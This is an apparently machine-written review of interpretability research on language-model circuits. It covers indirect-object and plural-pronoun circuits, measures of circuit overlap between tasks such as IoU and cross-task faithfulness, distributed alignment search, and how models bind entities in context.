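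"Suppress the repeated name and copy the other" is therefore a better description, though it covers more than one procedure. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence by identifying which signals from earlier components made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the recipient or the subject came first. Both used name mover 9.9, but it received very different signals in each. When the recipient came second, several heads marked that name with a feature that an automatic procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the model relied on more general cues about parallel structure. The labels came from another language model and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive, but the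 clusters do not depend on them.

### How much of the circuit the task requires

The task may be easier than a circuit of 26 heads suggests. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers only on a symbolic version of it. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker, after which the model must produce the other name. For "John Mary John" the answer is "Mary". There are six names and no other words, and the models have no MLPs.

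With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names about half the probability. With two heads it was right every time. The two heads were each half as wide, so the model had no more parameters than before, but it could now attend in two different ways at once. One head attends to both names at the start and raises the logits of both. The other raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. If $c$ and $w$ stand for the directions that favour the correct and wrong names, the sum is roughly

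$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

and the wrong name cancels out. The separation was not perfectly clean, since the second head also contributed somewhat to the sum of both names.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Its second head used what the first had written to decide where to attend, and accuracy fell by about 100 percent when Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's query. Models can therefore solve this small task in at least two ways, with heads working in parallel or in sequence.

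Two heads can evidently handle both duplicate detection and exclusion, so the task does not require GPT-2's longer chain. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models are more complex because those models are trained for many tasks at once. This fits the evidence that GPT-2's heads also work on random tokens. The model may have built its answer from parts it learned for other purposes.

The comparison is limited because the names always occupy the same positions in the symbolic task, whereas GPT-2 has to find them in sentences of varying form and process thousands of other words. Every training batch also contained all 60 possible inputs, so perfect accuracy does not show that the small model would work on a new pair of names. The analysis of its heads is better evidence that it learned a rule. We can conclude that a circuit's size is a poor guide to how difficult its task is, but not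 that the other 24 heads in GPT-2 are unnecessary.

### Plural pronouns and a contrast that changes two things

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* studies a task in which the model must combine two people into one group and choose a pronoun for them, whereas IOI only requires it to repeat a name. A natural continuation of "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" is "them". Replacing "sister" with "bike" makes "her" a natural continuation instead, since people do not usually wave at bikes.

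The experimenters generated 300 prefixes of each kind and kept the plural ones for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. They then patched activations from the bike sentences into the sister sentences and measured how much the probability of the plural pronoun fell. Their main results are for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 28 layers, and they report comparable attention patterns in a smaller Qwen model and GPT-2 medium.

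The experimenters found three groups of heads. The pronoun selection heads, in layer 23, act at the last word before the pronoun. They attend to both Mary and the sister in the plural sentences but mainly to Mary in the bike sentences. They receive information from earlier plurality formation heads. In the plural sentences, the most influential of these earlier heads attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but in the bike sentences its attention stops at "her". A pronoun interpretation head in layer 13 links pronouns already in the text to their antecedents, such as "he" to John. If the experimenters add "them" to the end of the sentence, this head attends from "them" to the whole phrase.

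We would expect these patterns if the model forms a plural entity and then refers to it. But replacing "sister" with "bike" also replaces a person with an object, so a head that detected only whether the second noun was something one could wave at would respond to the same contrast. This problem particularly affects the evidence for the link between the plurality formation and pronoun selection heads, because the experimenters established that link by replacing information at "sister" with information from "bike".

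The experimenters also tested phrases like "Mary with her sister." These still mention two people, but "with" makes a plural pronoun much less likely than "and" does. The leading plurality formation head hardly attends to the sister in these sentences, so it cannot be responding to animacy alone. Patching at the conjunction also affects the prediction. The head may still be responding to the word "and" rather than to the group that "and" forms.

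A fuller control would vary animacy and grouping independently. Besides the two sentences about Mary and her sister, it would include "When John saw the lamp and the chair, he pointed at" and the same sentence with "and" changed to "with". This change should affect heads that represent a plural entity, whether the pair consists of people or objects, but should not affect heads that detect people.

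Even then, the heads might represent grammatical number in general. Verb agreement can test this, because "Mary and her bike" takes the plural verb "were" although the natural pronoun in the waving sentence is "her". If patching the same heads also changes "were" to "was", they are not specific to reference. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* leaves open whether its circuit is unique to coreference. It also reports no test of faithfulness or completeness, so it is unclear how much of the model's choice the three groups account for.

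### A separate pathway for understanding the situation?

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) did compare reference with a closely matched grammatical control in an earlier study, *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. They asked whether a language model builds a situation model, psychologists' term for a reader's representation of people, events and relations that the text leaves partly unstated. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul. If "successful" becomes "available", "he" refers to George. To see why, a reader has to know how a phone call can fail.

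Yamakoshi and colleagues assembled 200 such pairs and made a version of each in which grammar alone determines the answer. In "They tried to call George but ___ wasn't ___", the singular verb shows that the first blank refers to George, and changing it to "weren't" makes the blank refer to "they". Because the last word is hidden, knowledge about phone calls doesn't help. The researchers tested several encoder models, which can use words after the gap, and focused on the largest version of ALBERT because it performed best. They swapped ALBERT's internal activations between the two sentences of a pair and measured how much its preference between the candidates changed.

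In the grammatical version, the information went fairly directly from the verb to the gap. In the situational version, it first spread from "successful" or "available" to other parts of the sentence, such as the comma or the words "tried to call", and then reached the two names. Finally, in the last layer, a head at the gap selected one of them. In this version, 23 of the model's 64 heads had a detectable effect. Some of these also mattered in the grammatical version, but often at different layers and positions. Yamakoshi and colleagues inferred that the two kinds of pronoun resolution use at least partly distinct pathways.

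The matched control makes this stronger evidence of specificity than a circuit traced on one task alone. In ALBERT, however, distinct pathways can use the same weights, because every layer shares them and the same 64 heads recur 12 times. When a head acts at the comma in one layer and at the gap in another, the model is applying the same weights at different points, and the route the information takes is what differs.

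The longer route need not involve a situation model either. The control removed the need for world knowledge, but it also moved the decisive cue from a meaningful word to the form of a verb next to the gap. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit might reflect word associations, as when "tasty" suggests a pie rather than a boat. They checked whether the cue word's initial vector was closer to the right candidate, and this comparison solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right. Crude associations are therefore an unlikely explanation, though associations that depend on several words could still play a part. A further control might use sentences in which a meaningful word settles the answer by association alone. If information took the same long route in those sentences, the route would be part of how the model processes word meaning in general.

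The model solved 63 of the 200 situational pairs, under a third, compared with 88.5 percent in the grammatical version, so the study describes how a weak model behaved on the pairs it solved. Even the March 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, solved only 67 percent of the situational pairs, while people solved 94 percent.

Researchers have since studied reference inside models that read from left to right. These models need a different kind of test because they process the pronoun in the phone sentence before "successful", so they cannot use that word to resolve it. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* avoids this problem by putting all the relevant information before the pronoun, and its bike sentences still draw on knowledge of what people wave at. The sentences about daughters and tutors that Leon Villagra and colleagues used in their interventions also involve unstated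 knowledge. Researchers could better test whether a model uses different components for situational and grammatical cues by repeating the comparison in a left-to-right model that solves most of the pairs and has separate weights for each layer.

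## Whether different tasks use the same circuit

Tracing a circuit on one task cannot show whether the model uses the same parts for other tasks. To find out, researchers compare the circuits for several tasks, or disable one task's circuit and test the model on another. The reasoning comes from neuropsychology, which studies how the mind is organised by looking at which abilities people lose and keep after brain damage.

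### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage harms one ability and spares another. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 study of patients with a severe loss of grammar who could still do arithmetic, including calculations with a nested structure. A natural inference is that arithmetic does not need the damaged system.

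The standard objection is that one task may be harder than the other. Suppose that a single system handles both, and that damage reduces its capacity from 100 units to 60. If understanding a complex sentence takes 80 units and doing a sum takes 50, the patient can still do sums but can no longer understand complex sentences. Similarly, removing any twenty attention heads from a language model might ruin a task that the model could barely do and have no visible effect on an easy one.

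A double dissociation adds the opposite case, in which different damage harms the second ability and spares the first. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the capacity that a single shared system has left after each kind of damage, and let $P_X$ and $P_Y$ be performance on the two tasks, neither of which gets worse as capacity rises. Then

$$P_X(r_1) < P_X(r_2) \implies r_1 < r_2 \implies P_Y(r_1) \le P_Y(r_2)$$

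If two tasks depended on exactly the same parts, one kind of damage could not be worse for task X while another kind was worse for task Y. A double dissociation is this pattern, so the two tasks must depend on at least partly different parts. They could still share nine parts out of ten, because damage to the tenth part of each would produce a perfect double dissociation.

### From names to colours

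Merullo and colleagues compared the names task (IOI) with a task about coloured objects. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did badly on the coloured-objects task. The prompt for that task gives one solved example, then describes a table with, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. On the names task it preferred the right name every time.

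The researchers traced both circuits by path patching and kept the top 2 percent of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 percent) were in both. Both circuits have mover heads, which copy the answer, and heads that detect repeated words.

The circuits differ in how they steer the movers. In the names task, three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, as in GPT-2 small, and a negative mover head lowers that name's logit. In the colours task, three "content gatherer" heads instead identify which object the question is about and direct the movers towards that object's colour.

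To test the gatherers, Merullo and colleagues stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three colours. When the researchers did the same to three heads picked at random from the same layers, accuracy stayed at about 49.9 percent, so the drop depended on which heads they blocked.

The inhibition heads provide half of a double dissociation. Patching in their output from another prompt hurt performance on the names task, but on the colours task it increased the model's preference for the right answer by 1 to 3 percent. Difficulty cannot explain this, because the names task is the easier of the two. To complete the double dissociation, blocking the gatherers would have to leave performance on the names task intact. We would expect that because the gatherers are not among the most important heads for that task,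 but their low ranking is weaker evidence than a direct test.

Merullo and colleagues then tried to improve the model's performance on the colours task. The three inhibition heads were active there, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5 percent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 percent when they changed only the negative mover.

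The size of the improvement is limited evidence of a shared circuit, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong and so gave the model information it had failed to work out. The negative mover also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. The effect of the inhibition heads on the movers is better evidence. Once the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the movers attended less to those colours, just as they attend less to the repeated name in the names task. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works the same way on very different text.

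Merullo and colleagues conclude that at least part of the names circuit belongs to a more general circuit for selecting among competing alternatives in the text. Their experiments support this for the movers and for the movers' response to inhibition. They also show that GPT-2 medium does not use that response well on the colours task without intervention.

### Measures of overlap and their chance level

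The figure of 78 percent is an intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number of parts in either. If the circuits have $n_1$ and $n_2$ parts and share $k$ of them,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{k}{n_1 + n_2 - k}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. If the circuits differ in size, it is below 1 even when the larger contains all of the smaller. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for subject-verb agreement contains 0.71 percent of a model's edges on average, and the circuit for coloured objects contains 3.00 percent. The IoU of circuits of these sizes can be at most 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24.

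Recall measures how much of one circuit the other contains. The share of the second circuit that the first contains is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{k}{n_2}$$

If the agreement and colours circuits had an IoU of 0.11, they would share about 0.37 percent of the model's edges. The colours circuit would contain about 52 percent of the agreement circuit, while the agreement circuit would contain 12 percent of the colours circuit. IoU can therefore be low even when a large circuit includes half of a small one. Recall can be misleadingly high, because a large circuit tends to contain much of any small one.

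To judge whether an overlap is high, we need to know what chance would produce. Take a model with 100,000 edges and two circuits of 1,000 edges each, both chosen at random. Each edge in one circuit has a 1 percent chance of being in the other, so we expect them to share about 10 edges. The IoU is then

$$\frac{10}{1000 + 1000 - 10} \approx 0.005$$

For an IoU of 0.11, the number of shared edges $k$ has to satisfy $k/(2000 - k) = 0.11$, which gives about 198. Hanna and colleagues calculate the probability of such a result from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. For two circuits of $n$ edges in a model with $N$ edges, the probability of sharing exactly $k$ is

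$$p(k) = \frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{N-n}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is about 3 edges, so random circuits would practically never share 198.

### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues tested whether models separate grammar and word meaning from reasoning and knowledge. Their main set has five grammar and word-meaning tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, and five reasoning and knowledge tasks. The latter include the names task, the colours task and a boxes task, in which the model must name what one of several boxes contains. These three tasks resemble coreference, so the study also shows how similar their circuits are.

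The researchers studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task they ranked the edges by estimated importance and took the smallest set that met their 0.85 threshold for faithfulness. The median IoU between tasks was 0.11. The average IoU among the names, colours and boxes tasks was 0.27, or about 425 shared edges in the example above. The highest value, 0.43, was between two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

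An IoU of 0.27 is fairly high, since even near-identical tasks reach only 0.43. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of the same task, for example by adding a third person to the names task, and compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants. The median IoU was between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on how well each circuit worked on the other variant. Their circuits contained a fixed 5 percent of edges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the circuits for names, colours and boxes overlap about half as much as those for two versions of one task.

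Hanna and colleagues also added a task called Echo, which has no linguistic structure. After two solved examples, the model sees four random tokens and must repeat the last one. If the circuits for the names, colours and boxes tasks overlapped only because all three tasks copy a word from the text, Echo's circuit should overlap with them about as much as they overlap with one another. It overlapped slightly more with these three than with most others, but was not especially similar to any of them. Plain copying therefore seems to account for some of their similarity, but not most.

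Echo's circuit was also relatively similar to the circuit for hypernymy, a task in which the model completes "Roses are a type of" with "flower". That answer is not in the text, so copying cannot explain this similarity. Hypernymy has a large circuit, and large circuits have more edges that can overlap with another task's.

The three reference tasks also require the model to search for the answer, whereas in Echo the answer is always in the same place. A closer control would present random pairs of tokens, then repeat the first token of one pair, so that the model has to supply the second. This task would require look-up but involve no reference to people or objects. If its circuit overlapped with the boxes circuit as much as the names circuit does, look-up would be enough to explain the overlap between the names and boxes circuits.

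The five models also had modest accuracy on the names task, from 55 to 79 percent. GPT-2 small's 99.3 percent is not comparable, because that test only required the model to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Here the right name had to be the most probable of all tokens, so a model that continued "gave a bottle of milk to" with "the" would fail. But if the circuits average over successes and failures, they may mix different processes, which could make the names task look more or less like the others than it is.

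### When every task needs the same components

Random circuits are a weak baseline because some components matter for almost every task. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP in every circuit, and most of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP to another, at all depths of the model. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 edges in each circuit of the earlier example are common to all tasks, and the other 850 are random. Two circuits would then share about 157 edges, an IoU of 0.085. An observed IoU of 0.11 would be only a little higher, although it is 22 times the level for fully random circuits.

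When the researchers left the shared network out of the comparison, the circuits shrank to half their size or less. But the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, and the same tasks remained the most similar. The MLPs in the shared network therefore do not explain why the name, colour and box tasks resemble one another more than other tasks do.

The problem is easier to see in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) because its circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs. It covers six tasks, including the names task, addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. One of these models, Gemma 2 2B, has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, and its circuits at the standard size have about 24 components, nearly all of them MLPs. Two random sets of 24 from all 234 components would share two or three, for an IoU of about 0.05. If both sets came from the 26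 MLPs alone, they would share about 22, for an IoU of 0.86. In the Gemma models, the measured IoU between tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, with identical circuits for the names task and logic. A preference for MLPs is enough to produce overlaps this high.

Li and Subramani then tested whether each circuit is specific to its task by comparing the damage from disabling it with the damage from disabling other tasks' circuits. With the kind of attribution method Hanna and colleagues used, disabling a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage on average. With another method, the gap was 5.4 points. Yet disabling random components of the same kinds usually did less damage than disabling the circuit. A circuit can therefore matter more to a task than random components do, but little more than the circuits of unrelated tasks.

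The researchers also disabled only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. Disabling those specific to addition removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks, a clear single dissociation. No other task showed the reverse. Disabling the components unique to the names task's circuit had little effect even on that task.

The result was different when the circuits consisted of individual neurons inside the MLPs. Disabling a task's own circuit then lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. The exception was the names task, where disabling the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Neuron circuits are a poor test of that task because they contain no attention heads, which do the copying and steering in the names circuits traced so far. On most tasks, the neurons also varied a lot between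 examples. Those common to at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of shared circuits, including one by Merullo and colleagues, did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This objection applies only partly to the names and colours tasks, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads in those two circuits. MLPs that every task needs therefore could not have raised the 78 percent overlap.

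They also traced two comparison tasks in GPT-2 medium. In one, the model gives a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732. This circuit has 18 components and shares 4 with the colours circuit and 3 with the names circuit, for IoUs of about 0.10 and 0.07. In the other, the model names a country's capital. That circuit shares 4 of its 16 components with each of the earlier circuits, for an IoU of about 0.10. The comparison is somewhat unfair because both new circuits include MLPs, which could not match anything in the earlier ones. Even so, the IoU of 0.78 between the colours and names circuits is far above what two arbitrary tasks in this model would produce.

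Four of the seven heads in the capitals task are movers from the names and colours circuits. After "The capital of France is", they attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris". The prompt contains neither competing alternatives nor the answer, so these movers are more general than a selector. They seem to extract whatever is relevant at the position other components direct them to.

### Whether one circuit can do another's task

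IoU counts a crucial edge and a marginal one equally. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. To test task B's circuit on task A, the experimenter calculates faithfulness in the usual way, with intact and corrupted inputs from A, but keeps the edges of B's circuit intact instead of A's. A value near 1 means those edges are enough for task A, and a value near 0 means they do no better than the corrupted model.

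Hanna and colleagues found low values throughout. The median was 0.11 for pairs of tasks that test grammar or word meaning, and 0.14 for pairs that test reasoning or knowledge. For pairs with one task from each group, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The similarity between the names, colours and boxes tasks was clear from the edges but much less clear from these values.

These results are compatible because a circuit fails if it lacks one essential step. In GPT-2 medium, the colours circuit contains 25 of the 29 heads in the names circuit, a recall of 86 percent. But it lacks the inhibition heads, so the mover heads would receive little information about which name to avoid. A faithfulness near zero would then show that the colours circuit is not sufficient for the names task, despite this overlap.

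Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap between circuits does not necessarily mean independent mechanisms. They suggest that a few heavily used edges may support several tasks, so that circuits with little overlap still perform one another's tasks to some extent.

High cross-task faithfulness is also ambiguous, because one circuit can perform two tasks by containing two largely separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with a version of the boxes task and looked for one circuit that covers both. The circuit they found in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. In contrast, the circuit found on boxes alone scored only 0.12 on arithmetic, and the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Only 28 percent of the edges in the mixed circuit belonged to both single-task circuits, while 15 percent belonged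 only to the arithmetic circuit and 55 percent only to the boxes circuit.

Circuit size matters for the same reason. Kisako and colleagues compared calculating an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 with writing it out in words. When they fixed every circuit at 2.5 percent of the model's edges, the circuit for writing out could also calculate reasonably well in one model. When they instead kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, this transfer decreased in the model whose results they show. The larger circuits had probably included edges that writing out did not need.

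The calculation experiment is a useful model for studies of reference because it varied the input and the task separately. The circuits for calculating an expression and for writing it out were not notably similar, although the input was the same. The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were relatively similar. A study of reference could keep the technician passage unchanged and ask for the technician's pronoun in one condition and how the customer felt in another. If the circuits still overlapped heavily, the shared text could not be the whole reason, because the calculation experiment shows that circuits for the same input can differ.

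A pronoun in the answer evidently does not make a task mechanistically similar to other reference tasks. In one task from Hanna and colleagues' study, the model should continue "The heroine went home because" with "she". When tasks were grouped by which circuits could perform them, this one unexpectedly fell with verb agreement and other tasks of linguistic form, separately from names, colours and boxes. Kisako and colleagues likewise found that a similar pronoun task belonged with agreement and hypernymy. Each sentence mentions only one person, so the model has to match a gender but never has to choose a referent. The technician passage requires that choice, so its circuit might well belong to a different group.

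### Why the estimates differ

Merullo and colleagues report an IoU of 0.78 between the names and colours tasks, while Hanna and colleagues report 0.27. The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects this number, so the gap does not necessarily mean that they disagree about how much the tasks have in common.

| | Merullo and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 medium | Five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters |
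| Parts counted | Attention heads | Edges between heads, MLPs, input and output |
| Cut-off | Top 2 percent of heads at each stage | Smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 |
| Names and colours | 0.78 | About 0.27 (average including boxes) |
| Other tasks | About 0.07 to 0.10 | Median of 0.11 |

Larger models may spread the same work over more heads. In two larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the names task with the ten most important for the colours task. The two sets had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, but four of the ten heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL acted as movers on both tasks. The two tasks may therefore use the same algorithm even where their most important heads differ.

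Counting edges instead of heads also lowers the overlap. Suppose a circuit has three heads that detect repetition, three that steer and five that copy. Every detecting head connects to every steering head, every steering head to every copying head, and every copying head to the output, making 9 + 15 + 5 = 29 edges. A second circuit has the same detecting and copying heads but three different steering heads. The two circuits share 8 of 14 heads, an IoU of 0.57. Replacing the steering heads changes every edge that enters or leaves them, so the circuits share only the five edges to the output, out of 53 in total, an IoU of 0.09.

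Real models show a similar difference. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, at the same circuit size, components overlap substantially more than edges in every pair of tasks it compares. Hanna and colleagues repeated their own analysis with whole components, and the names, colours and boxes tasks again stood out for their overlap, while most other pairs had little. These circuits took up about a quarter of the model on average. Two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of about 0.14, so component overlap needs a different baseline from edge overlap.

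The method used to find a circuit may matter even more. Li and Subramani compared two automatic methods on the same tasks and models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. Merullo and colleagues traced their circuits stage by stage and Hanna and colleagues used an automatic estimate, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.27 is weak evidence that their results disagree.

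Within each study, where the method is constant, names and colours are clearly more similar than most pairs of tasks. They are about eight times as similar as other pairs in GPT-2 medium, and two to three times as similar in the newer models. Part of this gap may come from the choice of comparison tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose two that they expected to differ. A more direct test would be to find the steering heads for names and for colours in one of the newer models, disable each group separately, and measure performance on both tasks each time. If disabling each group mainly harmed its own task, while disabling the mover heads harmed both, that would show that the steering heads are specific to each task and the mover heads are shared.

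## Interventions that separate rival mechanisms inside the model

Circuit comparisons show which heads two tasks share, but one head or layer can carry several kinds of information. When a model reaches the gap in the technician passage, a single vector in its residual stream may hold the technician's pronoun, the most recent pronoun and the pronoun that fits the job's stereotype. Patching in the whole vector from another passage replaces all three, so a changed answer doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, researchers have to swap one kind of information and leave the others in place.

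### Distributed alignment search

A model can spread one piece of information over many numbers in a vector, and each number can help store several pieces. To handle this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS rotates the vector so that one kind of information falls into its own dimensions.

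A small example shows why the rotation is necessary. Suppose that two numbers, $x$ and $y$, together store the technician's pronoun $b$ and the latest pronoun $r$, with "they" coded as 1, "she" as 0 and "he" as −1:

$$x = 0.8b - 0.6r, \qquad y = 0.6b + 0.8r$$

In the original passage, the technician is "they" and the customer is "she", so $b = 1$, $r = 0$ and the vector is (0.8, 0.6). In a second passage, the technician is "he" and the customer is "they", so the vector is (−1.4, 0.2). Researchers call the passage they modify the "base" and the passage they copy from the "source".

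If we copy only $x$ from the source, the base vector becomes (−1.4, 0.6). This corresponds to $b = -0.76$ and $r = 1.32$, so both pronouns have changed. Rotating first avoids the problem, because

$$0.8x + 0.6y = b, \qquad -0.6x + 0.8y = r$$

In rotated form, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (−1, 1). We copy the source's first number into the base to get (−1, 0), then rotate back to (−0.8, −0.6). This changes only the technician's pronoun. A model that relies on that pronoun should answer "he", while a model that relies on the latest pronoun should still answer "she".

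Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS learns it. The vector after a swap is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1 - m) \odot R h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $m$ has a 1 for each rotated dimension to swap and a 0 for the rest. The researcher specifies an algorithm, such as "answer with the technician's pronoun", which predicts the answer after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$, but not the model's own weights, to make the model's answers match the predictions as often as possible.

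The resulting score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For $N$ pairs of passages, with $a_i$ the model's answer after swap $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ the answer that the algorithm predicts,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}_i]$$

In the original method, the researcher has to choose how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed this step with Boundless DAS, which also learns the mask $m$. Each entry of $m$ starts between 0 and 1 and settles at 0 or 1 during training.

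### What an IIA score can hide

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret without a baseline. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price lay between two bounds, and tested four algorithms that would all solve the task. The two that compare the price with one or both bounds reached an IIA at least as high as the model's accuracy of 0.85. The other two peaked at about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for random rotations.

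The rotation in that study had 16.8 million adjustable parameters. With that many, DAS can raise IIA even in a large network with random weights. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion, in which patching a subspace changes the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

Even a perfect score for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can mislead researchers about what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. One subspace reached an IIA of 1.00 for the relation between the two words, such as the fact that a taxi is a car. But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace held the two words rather than their relation. In a small network that compared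 pairs of objects, the same check scored about 0.5, no better than chance, which suggests that this network did represent equality itself.

A middling score is also ambiguous, because it can be an average of near-perfect success on some pairs of inputs and failure on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a location that scored 0.78 for the final answer, although it tracked only C. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so swaps between such inputs almost always succeeded, while swaps between some other inputs failed.

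### How models retrieve bound entities

Before researchers applied DAS to pronouns, they used simpler swaps to study entity binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* used passages that say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and asked the model which city each person lives in. If the model attaches a tag to each person and each country, swapping the countries' tags should make it answer that Alice lives in Bangkok.

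The experimenters estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many passages. They then swapped the countries' tags by adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's. Accuracy, measured against the original pairings, fell from at least 99 percent to 3 percent or less. When they also swapped the people's tags, so that the tags matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

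Researchers also tested whether the tags were specific to the task. In a task with three people and three countries, they erased the tags and inserted replacements. Accuracy was 88 percent with tags from the same task, 80 percent with tags from a task about fruit and 71 percent with tags from one about coloured shapes. Random replacements gave 31 percent, close to chance. This is direct evidence of a mechanism shared across tasks, though not all tasks, since the model used a different kind of binding in one question-answering task.

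In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked what information the relevant heads carry. They gave Llama-7B a description of which object was in each of seven boxes and had it complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance. A circuit of 72 heads did equally well alone, while random circuits with as many heads at the same positions scored close to zero.

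Suppose the base prompt asks about its first box and the source prompt asks about its third. Patching heads that carry the object itself should make the model name the object in the source prompt's third box, while patching heads that carry its position should make the model name the object in the base prompt's third box. About 70 percent of the heads in two of the circuit's four groups carried position, and another group used that position to fetch the object. Further training on arithmetic, with no boxes in it, raised the model's accuracy to 82 percent. The circuit's original 72 heads then reached 72 or 73 percent alone, which suggests that the new training strengthened a mechanism the model already had.

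This reliance on position can be reconciled with the earlier finding that moving activations to a different place in the text hardly changes what they are bound to, if the tag is itself an order number, such as "second pair", that stays with the activations when an experimenter moves them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) calls such a signal an "order ID".

Order alone is not enough when the list is long. *Mixing Mechanisms* used pairs of prompts for which three ways of retrieving an answer give different results. In the base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenters patched the vector at the last position from the source into the base, just before the model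 retrieves an answer:

- A positional mechanism carries over "second pair" and gives "jam".
- A lexical mechanism carries over "Ann" and gives "ale".
- A reflexive mechanism carries over a pointer to "pie" and gives "pie".

If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

The reflexive result might only mean that the patch had copied a finished answer. To check, the experimenters changed the source so that its answer, "cod", did not occur in the base. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

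In lists of 20 groups, with three entities per group instead of two, position explained only about 20 percent of answers for groups in the middle of the list, where the position signal spread over neighbouring groups. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates order signals from lexical signals in the queries and keys of attention heads, where a mixture of the two would determine what a head attends to.

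The experimenters then built a formula that adds up the three signals and predicts the probability of each answer. To score it, they compared the predicted distribution $P$ with the observed distribution $Q$ using the Jensen-Shannon similarity:

$$\text{JSS}(P, Q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left[P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}\right], \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

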